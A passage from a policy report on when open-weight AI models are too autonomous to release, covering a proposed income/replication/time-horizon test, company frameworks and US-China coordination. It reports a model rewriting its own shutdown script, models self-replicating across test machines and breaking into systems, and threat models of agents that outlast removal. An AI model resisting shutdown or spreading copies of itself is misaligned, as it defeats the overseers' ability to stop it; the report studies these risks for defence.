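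Capability is a better basis for a release rule because anyone can instruct a capable model to copy itself, but a new instruction won't enable a model to keep track of a long installation if it can't already. Capability can be improved, though. Guan and colleagues improved their agent's copying considerably with better tools, and Air and colleagues did not train any of their models for replication, so a determined owner could probably beat their success rates. Evaluators would need to try both better tools and training before concluding that a model is incapable.

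Propensity still matters for accidents, because many people will run an open model exactly as they downloaded it. If a model often makes unnecessary copies of itself during ordinary work, that is a good reason to delay its release and fix the problem. But a developer can't use good behaviour in tests to justify publishing a model that can sustain itself.

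## How could an autonomy threshold for open release be written?

An autonomy threshold could keep a model's weights private only if the model can work for long periods, pay for its own computing, and set up new copies faster than people remove old ones. Requiring all three abilities would allow the release of many useful coding agents that a limit on time horizon alone would block. No company or government has adopted such a rule. This report constructs one from tests that researchers already run and others they have yet to build.

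DeepSeek has the closest existing policy, which it published on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will decide separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. It will assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, including self-replication. DeepSeek compares each new model with the best open model and with leading closed ones, rather than setting fixed numerical limits.

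In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, took a different approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They recommend stricter capability limits for open weights than for hosted models, but leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They would add it if such evidence appeared. Their finding fits the incidents so far, since the most serious ones involved models running on their developers' own computers. But few researchers have looked for such evidence, and testing whether people can remove a downloaded model's copies would supply some.

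### The five parts of a rule

The candidate rule works as follows, with invented numbers.

1. Evaluators test the weights in the best public scaffold, after adversarial fine-tuning.
2. They measure three abilities: completing long tasks, obtaining resources, and keeping copies running.
3. They set a cutoff for each. The model reaches all three if its time horizon is at least ten hours, its income covers its running costs in at least 5% of month-long runs, and its copies multiply at least as fast as a response team removes them.
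4. They raise each result by the improvement they expect other people to achieve in the year after release.
5. If all three adjusted results reach their cutoffs, the developer keeps the weights private for six months and then repeats the test. It may still host the model.

The tests must exclude a hosted service's filters, which can greatly change the results. ChinaTechNews reports that in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek will test every model it considers for open-weight release without filters. The candidate rule also adds retraining.

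Evaluators must decide whose retraining to imitate. Tse and colleagues describe four groups, from ordinary users who never modify the weights to teams with money, data and skills comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user can download a version that a stronger team has modified and shared, so evaluators should imitate the strongest team likely to share its work. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI imitated a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

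The scaffold needs similar effort. Meta gives its test agents tokens up to the point where more stop helping or the model runs out of context. Its staff also read the transcripts to look for easily fixed failures. An autonomy test needs both practices, because someone who downloads a model has months to fix small problems.

The income cutoff is set low, at 5%, because many people may launch the same model. If a thousand people each start an agent with a 5% chance of supporting itself, about 50 will succeed. With such a model, ten test runs would all fail about 60% of the time (0.95^10), while 60 runs would all fail about 5% of the time (0.95^60). Evaluators can run the 60 agents at the same time, so the larger test costs more but takes no longer.

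### Four forms of the test

A simpler rule could use only one of these abilities, or compare the model with others. Each form makes different mistakes.

| A model fails if it | Wrongly stopped | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Has a time horizon of ten hours or more | A coding agent that works overnight but can't earn money or copy itself | An agent that lives on short, repetitive jobs |
| Can install a working copy of itself | Most capable coding models | An agent that supports itself on one server, or whose owner makes the copies |
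| Has a long horizon, obtains resources and persists | A model that succeeds only with easy test customers and slow test defenders | An agent with a human helper, or one with a short horizon that survives on small jobs |
| Is more capable than the best open model | A harmless model that slightly beats weak competitors | A dangerous model that trails one already open |

**A time-horizon cutoff** is the cheapest to apply because METR already has the tasks, but it would mostly stop good assistants.

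**A replication test** measures something closer to the harm, but its results depend on how much help the agent gets. If evaluators give the agent access to the second machine, the rule would block even some open models from 2024. If the agent has to break in, the rule would mainly block the release of models that are good at security work, which a cyber test already covers.

**The joint test** makes fewer mistakes with ordinary assistants, but it needs careful design. Stolen computing has to count as a resource, or an agent that spreads by hacking would pass the test because it has no income. Evaluators should also repeat the test with one obstacle removed, such as by giving the agent a funded account. If its copies then spread, a person with a few thousand dollars could supply the only thing the model lacks, and the developer should treat the result as a near miss.

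The horizon requirement is the weakest part of the joint test. It mainly saves money by letting evaluators skip the month-long tests for a model that loses track of everything after an hour. But it would allow the release of an agent that sells short articles week after week. Dropping the requirement would make the rule stricter and testing more expensive.

**A relative test** is easy to keep up to date because it compares each model with the best ones available at the time. DeepSeek's policy shows how it could work. The policy rates a model L1 if it is weaker than the best open model in a given risk area, and DeepSeek can publish it under its standard procedure. A model that matches or beats the best open one but trails leading closed models is L2, and it needs safeguards, an analysis of how close it comes to the company's red lines, and approval from an ethics committee. A model that matches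 the leading closed models is L3. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can't publish an L3 model without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below those red lines.

DeepSeek rates each risk area separately, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still be rated L3 for loss of control. This is an advantage over ranking models by general ability.

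A purely relative rule isn't tied to how much harm a model could do. If the best open model could manage ten-minute tasks, the rule would block the release of one that could manage twenty-minute tasks, though neither could support itself. Small increases could also add up under such a rule. If it accepted each new release because its horizon was only 15% longer than the last, five releases would double the horizon (1.15^5 ≈ 2). OpenAI warned of this in 2025, when it advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk added by each release.

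DeepSeek's red lines are an absolute limit and should slow this drift. But DeepSeek doesn't have to do the red-line analysis for an L1 model. Once any developer has published a dangerously autonomous model, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one under its standard procedure. Whether the second release would add much harm depends on how easily people can substitute one model for the other.

### A worked example

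Suppose evaluators have fine-tuned a model as hard as they can, and the best version has a time horizon of six hours. The cutoff is ten hours, so the model passes on the day of release. But the evaluators expect other people to double the horizon within a year through better training and scaffolds. With this margin included, the horizon is 12 hours and the model fails.

Doubling the result before comparing it with the ten-hour limit effectively sets a five-hour limit for open weights. A developer that only hosts the model could use the ten-hour limit, because it can retest the model after each improvement and withdraw it if necessary.

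The outcome depends heavily on the forecast. If later tuning added only 60%, the model would reach 9.6 hours and pass. The measurement is also uncertain, and METR's confidence intervals for comparable results are wide enough to include both six and twelve hours.

The evaluators now apply the joint test to the same model. They start 60 agents with $300 each and give them 30 days to earn money. Each agent costs $170 a week to run, and the best 5% earn at least $90 a week. An agent earning $90 a week loses $80 a week and runs out of money on day 27.

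In a separate exercise, the evaluators give a group of copies enough money to rent more servers, and a response team tries to remove the copies. Each copy starts an average of 0.05 new copies a day, while the team removes 15% of the copies a day.

| Ability | At release | After an expected doubling | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 6 hours | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Weekly income in the best 5% of runs | $90 | $180 | $170 |
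| New copies per copy per day | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

After the expected doubling, the model could work for long enough and would just cover its costs. But the number of copies would still shrink by about 5% a day, so the company could publish the weights under the joint test. This holds unless later tuning triples the rate of copying.

The company would accept some risk that, within a year, someone would use its model to run an agent that pays its own bills. A hosting company could still switch that agent off, and the test suggests that its copies would not spread faster than defenders could remove them.

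Using the same margin for all three abilities is a simplification. Income also depends on finding customers, so it might grow more slowly than coding skill. A better scaffold could make copying much more reliable within a week, because many failed attempts to install a copy have simple causes. Evaluators would need a separate forecast for each ability.

### Forecasting improvement after release

Nobody yet has a reliable way to choose the margin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) surveys 16 unsolved problems, including how much simple changes can improve an open model. Training a model on a few examples, or having it reason repeatedly about a problem, can raise its abilities well above the advertised level. The survey concludes that researchers don't understand this latent ability well.

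Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that every gain came from later training. On the company's own coding benchmark, the gain was about 50%. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws also grew faster than Z.ai had expected.

On Moonshot's coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro improved much less over Kimi K3. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, the model's scores on professional-level tasks rose so little that the increase could have been due to chance.

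These figures don't show how much the models' time horizons grew, because a 50% gain on a benchmark could mean a small or large increase in task length. Overall progress of about tenfold a year gives a rough upper limit for the margin, because some of that growth comes from new base models, which can't improve weights already released. A one-year margin is therefore probably a factor of between one and ten. Doubling is plausible, but the evidence doesn't favor it over other values in that range.

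Company frameworks don't offer a better method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 25% on how well it explains its allowance for later improvements. The company mentioned a safety buffer but gave little detail on how it chose the buffer's size. The review also points out that reasoning models make later improvements easier, because users can often get better results by paying for more computation when they run the model.

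Better forecasts would need a record of how much past releases improved after publication. Evaluators could retest open models three, six and twelve months after publication, using the best scaffolds and modified versions available by then. This is easier with open weights than with hosted models, because the original files remain available unchanged. After retesting a dozen models, evaluators could set the margin at, say, the improvement that 90% of the models had stayed below.

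Researchers could use quick benchmarks to estimate a model's autonomy between full tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes this approach for weapons uplift, where human trials can take months. Researchers would train a statistical model on the results of past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores. They would run new trials as spot checks, or when predicted uplift crossed a threshold. The same approach could work for month-long autonomy tests once there are enough results to train the statistical model.

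### Is adversarial fine-tuning an upper bound?

Adversarial fine-tuning gives a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve with a model, though developers often describe it as a way to find the most the model could do. The candidate rule adds a margin for this reason.

OpenAI acknowledged that it might not have reached the maximum capability. Its training sets were fairly small, its scaffolds were simple, and it didn't restore the hazardous material it had filtered out of the original training data. It also left out self-improvement, partly because it thought a little extra training was unlikely to improve the relevant agentic abilities much.

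The hacking results give this view some support. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. The model had already received a lot of training in these skills, so OpenAI was not surprised that a little more training made no clear difference. GLM-5.3 is evidence against the view, since later training greatly improved its coding. Evaluators shouldn't assume that the next model will gain little because one model did.

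Casper and colleagues find that the field has no standard procedure for such tests. Results can change with the training data, the learning rate and the type of attack, and trying every combination would cost too much. Most research has examined fine-tuning, although people can also merge models or edit their weights directly. When their survey appeared in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

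Most of this research also concerns removing safeguards, which Casper and colleagues say may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models that resist thousands of training steps. Teaching a model to run a business for a month is a different problem, and their survey offers little evidence on how much it would cost. Until someone tries, adversarial fine-tuning can provide good evidence that a model exceeds an autonomy threshold, but only weak evidence that it falls well below one.

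### Would the rule ban the most useful models?

An autonomy threshold could stop the releases that people value most. The industry is already wary of restrictions. 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) reports that 25 companies and institutions, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter in July asking the US government not to limit open models too early. OpenAI and Google joined a few days later. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never supported a general ban and wanted safety tests for all of the strongest models.

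The objection is right about a time-horizon cutoff. A ten-hour limit with a twofold safety margin would block the release of any model with a horizon of five hours or more, and the best open models are probably already above that.

An agent that repairs software overnight, reads thousands of security logs or runs a long series of experiments would pass the joint test as long as it couldn't also support itself and spread. Few customers need a model that can survive a team's attempts to remove it, so a developer whose model failed could try to weaken that ability and keep the rest. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists removing dangerous abilities, pausing the release and switching to another version among DeepSeek's options when the company finds a risk unacceptable.

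It might be hard to weaken a model's ability to persist without also weakening useful skills. Filtering the training data works best for whole fields of knowledge, such as parts of biology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as hacking is to cyber defence. An agent sets up copies of itself with the same skills that a system administrator uses to install software and restore a failed server.

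The joint test also takes developers money and time, even when their models pass. In the worked example, running 60 agents for 30 days would cost about $44,000, excluding staff and fine-tuning. A large company could easily afford this, but a university group might not, and the test would cost far more for a model that needs 64 accelerators. A month is also a long delay when developers release new versions every two or three months.

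The larger drawback is that the joint test only postpones the conflict between usefulness and safety, perhaps by a year or two. An agent that can run a customer's business can probably run one for itself, so as models improve, more of the best ones will fail all three parts of the test. The test would then restrict useful models too, and independent researchers would lose access to the weights they most need to study.

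### Staged and restricted release

A developer can delay a model's open release instead of publishing it immediately or keeping it private forever. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities.

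A short delay before release suits cyber risk because defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws. For autonomy, a two-week delay would be too short to finish a month-long test. A longer delay would help only if someone used it to improve defences, for example if hosting companies learned to recognise the model's attempts to rent servers.

Staged release could also improve the forecast. Casper and colleagues discuss letting customers fine-tune a hosted model, with few restrictions on the training data, before the developer publishes it, so that the developer can see how people would modify it. After three months, evaluators could test the most autonomous versions that customers had made. A margin based on those results would be much better than a guess. None of the ten popular open language models in the survey had documentation that mentioned staged release.

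Restricted downloads are less useful for this risk. Vetted researchers could study the weights, but one leak would have the same effect as publication. Splitting the model is more promising in theory. The developer publishes most of the weights and keeps the rest on its own server, so every copy depends on a service the developer can switch off. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and sending data to and from the server slows the model down. Users also could not run it offline.

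Staged release therefore works best for a model near the cutoff. For a model that clearly passes all three parts of the capability test, it only postpones the decision.

### Who would run the test, and what would move the cutoff

An outside evaluator should run the test, because a developer that wants to publish has a reason to fine-tune half-heartedly. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI, or a non-profit such as METR, could run it if they received the weights before release. Sharing weights early is normally a security risk, but the risk matters less when the company plans to publish them within weeks. Hosting companies and payment services would also need to take part so that agents faced realistic obstacles.

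DeepSeek keeps the decision inside the company. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also usefully requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins for the most capable models, so outsiders may be unable to check the most important decisions.

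A common test would also make companies' decisions comparable. CFG points out that one company can do minimal evaluation and then publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The cutoff should change when the danger changes. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be above or below a threshold depending on how well society can absorb the harm. The persistence test partly accounts for this, because it measures copying against current defences. If hosting companies learned to remove 30% of copies a day, a model would need to copy itself twice as fast to fail the test. If a new technique let large models run on cheap home computers, defenders would have more places to search, and the cutoff would fall without a change to the rule.

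Evaluators should lower the cutoff if retests show that published models improve more than expected, or if agents in the real world survive longer than they did in tests. They should raise it if models that failed turn out to be easy to contain. The availability of stronger models is a poor reason to raise it, because it doesn't make an autonomous agent easier to stop.

Meta reviews its framework at least once a year, but at the current rate of progress an autonomy rule would need a review about every three months. Individual models also need retesting after important changes, which Tse and colleagues list as changes to training data, later training, architecture, tools and the method of release. A developer can use that list to decide when to retest its own new versions, but once the weights are public, someone else has to watch for modified copies and retest them.

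## Would withholding an autonomous model help if others release one?

Withholding an autonomous model would help until another developer published one with similar abilities. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI found on cyber tasks, the delay would be short. It could still prevent harm if hosting companies used the time to get better at finding and removing agents. But withholding a model no more autonomous than the best open ones would prevent very little harm.

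### The marginal-risk argument

A common objection to withholding a model is that people can get much the same thing elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use this idea to assess risk. They argue that an open model should be judged by how much risk it adds beyond that from closed models and older tools such as web search. By this measure, a model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds no risk, even if the facts are alarming.

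Showing that a release adds risk requires working through six steps. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the steps for deliberate misuse, but the steps also fit a self-sustaining agent fairly well.

| Step | What someone would have to show for a self-sustaining agent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who launches the agent, with what money and skill, and how it does harm | Clear about the launch, vague about the path to a catastrophe |
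| Existing risk | How much harm botnets, worms and agents on current open models already do | Botnets are familiar, but nobody has counted the agents |
| Existing defences | How quickly hosting companies, banks and police remove such agents | No measurements |
| Marginal risk | That the new model supports itself or outlasts defenders more often than the best open model | Comparisons only in simplified tests |
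| New defences | Whether hosting companies could adapt, and at what cost | Proposals that few people have tried |
| Uncertainty | How much the model might improve after release, and what else could change the answer | Wide ranges |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that the six fell short of showing an added risk, not that they were wrong. The method can also count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk from open models that make sexual images of real people without their consent, but little from those that search for software flaws, since attackers and defenders already had tools for this.

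They set aside AI takeover as speculative, and their study covers misuse rather than accidents. It therefore leaves out an agent that keeps running after its shop goes bankrupt, since nobody has misused it. They also say their method isn't a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

The gaps in the table therefore don't settle whether a company should publish. A missing test isn't evidence of safety, and a release, unlike a delay, is irreversible. But a regulator who needed no evidence could block any model by naming an untested danger. A fair compromise would require the developer to supply the comparison in the fourth row, since it has its own model and can download the best open one. It could test both models against the same response team in the same month.

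Marginal risk also depends on who releases first. If two companies have equally autonomous models, the first to publish adds nearly all the risk and the second adds almost none. If each publishes because it expects the other to, the public faces the whole risk, and each company can claim that its own release made no difference. A developer should therefore treat a rival's expected release as a limit on how long withholding will work, not as a release that has already happened.

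### Who has to wait for a substitute

Commey's economic model is based on how long each group would take to get a substitute, rather than on whether one exists. A substitute might be a rival's open model, stolen weights, access bought through an intermediary, or a model trained on the withheld model's answers. Well-funded adversaries can pursue several of these routes at once, while a small hospital trying to protect its network may have none. Withholding a model could therefore delay the hospital more than its attackers.

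The main formula gives the capability that an immediate release adds to a group by time t, compared with withholding the model:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the rate at which the group obtains substitutes. The term e^(−λt) is the chance that the group still has no substitute at time t. If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), Commey's baseline rates give these results after one year:

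| Group | Rate per year (λ) | Average wait for a substitute | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | Close to 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 |

Releasing the model helps sophisticated adversaries less than it helps defenders, because the adversaries would more often have found a substitute anyway. It most helps casual misusers, who rarely have an alternative.

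Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured how quickly any of these groups obtains substitutes. The comparison between adversaries and defenders is also easy to reverse. Commey's baseline makes the released model somewhat more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95), which changes the one-year figures to 0.43 and 0.47. Release would then add more for adversaries than for defenders over any period shorter than about seven months.

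The general point about different groups is more reliable than the numbers. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, published a similar argument about export bans: a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups depend more on open ones.

A larger gain for defenders doesn't prove that release is the better policy. Commey compares four policies, also counting misuse, the benefits of access and a one-time penalty for losing the ability to recall the model. With the baseline numbers, the best policy gives selected defenders the model about 21 months before everyone else. Immediate release with safeguards scores slightly lower, hosted-only access comes third, and immediate release with minimal restrictions comes last.

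The ranking changes with the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and hosted access was best in 18% of them. That share was 2.5% in the quarter of cases with the least casual misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. These percentages depend on the range Commey allowed for each input, so they aren't probabilities. With narrower ranges, hosted access was best in 8% of cases, and with wider ones, in 32%.

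### When the harm is a self-sustaining agent

Commey's approach suits cyberattacks, where defenders can repair flaws with the same tool that adversaries use to find them. With a self-sustaining agent, casual users matter most, because a hobbyist who launches one out of curiosity could do as much damage as a criminal.

A single careless person may also be enough, provided the agent's copies multiply faster than defenders remove them. Suppose 1,000 people have access to such a model, and each has a 0.5% chance of starting a population of agents that nobody stops. The chance that at least one person does is 99% (1 − 0.995^1000). Halving the number of people with access lowers it only to 92%. The developer would have to limit access to about ten people to lower it to 5%. A policy that delays most users but not all could therefore fail almost completely, even though it would look successful if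 judged by users' average capability.

Commey's assumption that casual misusers have almost no substitutes also no longer holds when a rival publishes, because they can download the rival's model on the same day as everyone else. If a comparable open model takes five months to appear on average, every group's rate is at least 2.4 a year, and an earlier release has added at most 0.09 (e^(−2.4)) to any group after one year. After three months, it could still have added 0.55. Withholding would therefore make a real difference for a few months, but very little after a year. This calculation is rough because, as Commey points out, the time until an open model matches a closed one isn't the same as the time a particular person needs to get it working.

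Releasing an autonomous model may cause permanent harm, such as a population of agents that people can't remove. Commey's baseline sets the one-time loss from a safeguarded open release at 0.38 in arbitrary units. If the loss were about 0.73, hosted access would beat immediate release. Nobody knows whether the loss from such a population would be twice what Commey assumed or a thousand times as large, so the ranking for this harm depends mostly on a guess.

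A rival's release weakens the argument from permanence, though, because withholding then only delays the loss. At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, a five-month delay reduces the loss's present value by only 14%. Any larger benefit would have to come from what defenders did during those months.

Hardware requirements could delay careless users further. Few hobbyists have the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, and Commey's model allows for a gap between downloading a model and being able to use it. That gap may not last, since DeepSeek published six smaller versions of its R1 model on the same day as the original. People can also pay a hosting company to run an open model, often very cheaply. AISI estimated that a hacking run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. The hardware requirement therefore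 helps most by keeping agents dependent on renting their models from hosting companies, which can see them and cut them off.

Some of Commey's conclusions still hold for self-sustaining agents. Withholding a model takes nothing away from someone who already has an adequate substitute. Safeguards that experts can strip out may still stop a casual user from launching an agent. A period of early access for defenders is useful only if they finish preparing before the danger arrives, and Commey gives a formula for the chance that they do:

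P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ is again the adversaries' rate, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. For agents, the defenders would mostly be hosting and payment companies learning to recognise the model's behaviour. At the baseline rates (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), early access succeeds 60% of the time if it lasts six months and 9% of the time if it lasts two weeks, as it did before GLM-5.3's release. If substitutes arrive after five months on average, the six-month success rate falls to 47%.

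Commey's finding that release can help defenders more than attackers is harder to apply to autonomous models. A maintainer with a better model can repair more software, but a small business with a better agent is no better at removing an agent that someone else is running.

### The case for openness

The industry's main statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter from July. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including developers' loss of control over the model and the difficulty of tracing modified versions. They argue that restrictions would be the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.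 They add that many independent teams can find flaws that one company would miss, and that if everything runs on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

Hugging Face's experience in July supports the defensive argument, because it turned to GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues more broadly that guardrails on closed models can stop people from finding and repairing security holes. But defenders don't necessarily need a public release. Commey suggests that important operators keep a vetted model, which need not be public, on their own machines, or that providers offer an emergency mode to identified responders. Either option would help a large hosting company but wouldn't reach the thousands of volunteers who maintain open-source software, so the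 defensive argument still applies to them.

The argument from scrutiny is weaker for weights than for ordinary software. In *通篇不提中国AI的公开信*, a Chinese commentary on the letter, 王智远 (2026) objects that a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. In his view, the signatories' argument is really that open models are safe because people can test them. Such testing still has some value, since outsiders can't fully test a closed model. But outsiders would test for autonomy only after the release, when a bad result could no longer prevent it.

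Some defenders of openness point out that the worst incident so far came from a closed developer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) contrasts Kimi K3's launch with OpenAI's disclosure, five days later, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in is a good reason to limit what companies do with unreleased models, but it is weak evidence about open release.

Companies on both sides of the debate have commercial interests in it. Those that sell chips, cloud services or applications gain when models are cheap, while those that sell access to closed models lose customers to free ones. Commey argues that these incentives can produce too much restriction or too much release, because neither kind of company bears all the consequences of its choice. A developer's position on release is therefore poor evidence about the risk.

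Open weights benefit research, but unevenly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that several kinds of AI safety and interpretability research require the weights, and that companies undermine replication when they retire closed models. They add that some research also needs the training data, which most open releases don't include.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, weighed this trade-off in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) for open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated, with great uncertainty, that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. But he thought the benefits were probably larger. Outside researchers could use the weights to study how to control more powerful systems, and the public would see sooner what AI could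 do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk would outweigh many deaths. He didn't campaign for such releases, because the deaths would be much more certain than the benefit.

Greenblatt reached a different conclusion about autonomy. He expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could replicate and adapt on their own, or could speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by 1.5 times. He ranks the risks this way because he believes loss of control is the larger danger. Current company practice is nearly the reverse, since companies may stop a release over a weapons result but usually not over a replication result. A reader who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely would reject the benefit he claims for weapons-capable models, and would also have less reason to worry about autonomous ones.

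One commenter questioned Greenblatt's estimate of the research benefit, having found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest open models at all. The commenter said researchers mostly worked with versions of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If that is right, a threshold that stopped only the most autonomous models would do fairly little harm to safety research. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. He also said that the case for open weights would weaken if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

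He guessed that large companies and governments probably wouldn't want to publish models capable of replication, so campaigners didn't need to focus on preventing such releases. That guess now seems less reliable, because by late 2026 open models had copied themselves across undefended test machines and developers were still publishing stronger ones. Those tests fall well short of real-world replication, but few developers have said at what point they would stop publishing.

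### If only American developers adopted the rule

An American threshold would do little by itself to change what people can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot in Beijing, trails closed models by much less than Amazon's Ergo does. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best weights private anyway, so the rule would mainly affect companies such as Meta and Amazon, whose customers could switch to a Chinese model. Brookings warns that such rules would let other countries take the lead in open models.

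The rule would matter if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones. Withholding it would preserve a lead of some months. The lead might shrink if the company still sold access, because rivals could train models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The White House accused Moonshot of doing this on a large scale. But Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so keeping a model entirely private might not extend the lead much.

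Restricting chips can't replace getting other developers to agree. A second article in Just Security, from August 2026, argues that Chinese companies have kept releasing better open models despite American export controls. These controls may slow training of future models, but as Commey notes, they can't stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

A simple example shows why partial adoption has limited effect. Suppose five developers have models that could support themselves and spread, and each has a 30% chance of publishing within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). That chance falls to 76% if one developer commits to withholding, and to 51% if three do. Most of the reduction comes when the last few developers commit, but they also have the most to gain by refusing, because no one else would be offering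 such models.

A company that adopts the rule first probably wouldn't remove much of the risk through its own restraint, but it could still do some good. It would have to build the month-long tests, work out what they cost and publish the results, which other developers could then use.

### What an agreement would need

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI incidents, though not about release. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks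 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The American and Chinese governments would first need to agree on what a release threshold should prevent. Uren describes both as moving against open weights for their own reasons. American officials mainly accuse Chinese companies of stealing technology, and Uren suspects that Beijing won't long tolerate increasingly dangerous models with removable safeguards. Self-sustaining agents are a better subject for agreement than technology theft or military advantage, because neither government gains from software it can't switch off. But Chinese developers don't yet agree among themselves. DeepSeek's policy covers self-replication, while Z.ai's framework leaves out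 loss of control.

The two countries would also need the same test and an absolute cutoff, because a relative one would rise whenever a company outside the agreement published a stronger model. With an absolute cutoff, companies inside the agreement could keep withholding their models, but they would give up sales to prevent less and less harm. The agreement should therefore specify in advance what happens after such a release. Members might keep withholding for three more months while hosting companies respond, then review the rule.

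Checking compliance would be easier than in most arms agreements in one respect, because nobody can secretly publish a model to the whole world. Each government could test its own developers' models before release and share the scores, and the other could download the weights afterwards and repeat the tests. The repeat tests would probably expose a false score within a couple of months. By then nobody could recall the model, so the risk of being caught would deter cheating only if both governments also cared about the next release.

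China already has part of a system for regulating open releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed a registration process in October for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The government's draft export controls would tighten oversight of technology transfers abroad, and officials could add an autonomy test to the registration process. The United States has no equivalent step for open weights and would probably need a new law to create one.

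Withholding would also be harder for China than for the United States. Uren quotes a Z.ai product director saying in 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models. American companies with established hosted services can give up open release more easily. A narrow threshold would reduce this problem, since it would apply only to models that could earn enough to cover their own running costs and keep ahead of a response team, and developers could still sell access to those models. Chinese companies might reasonably ask for something in return, such as assurance that foreign customers could keep using their hosted services.

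An agreement between only two countries to withhold autonomous models wouldn't be enough for long. Mistral publishes models from France, and falling costs will let more developers reach any fixed level of autonomy. The agreement might hold while the current leaders are the only ones able to build such a model, but at the present rate of progress that could be a year or less. Members would also have to protect the weights of withheld models, because thieves could publish them.

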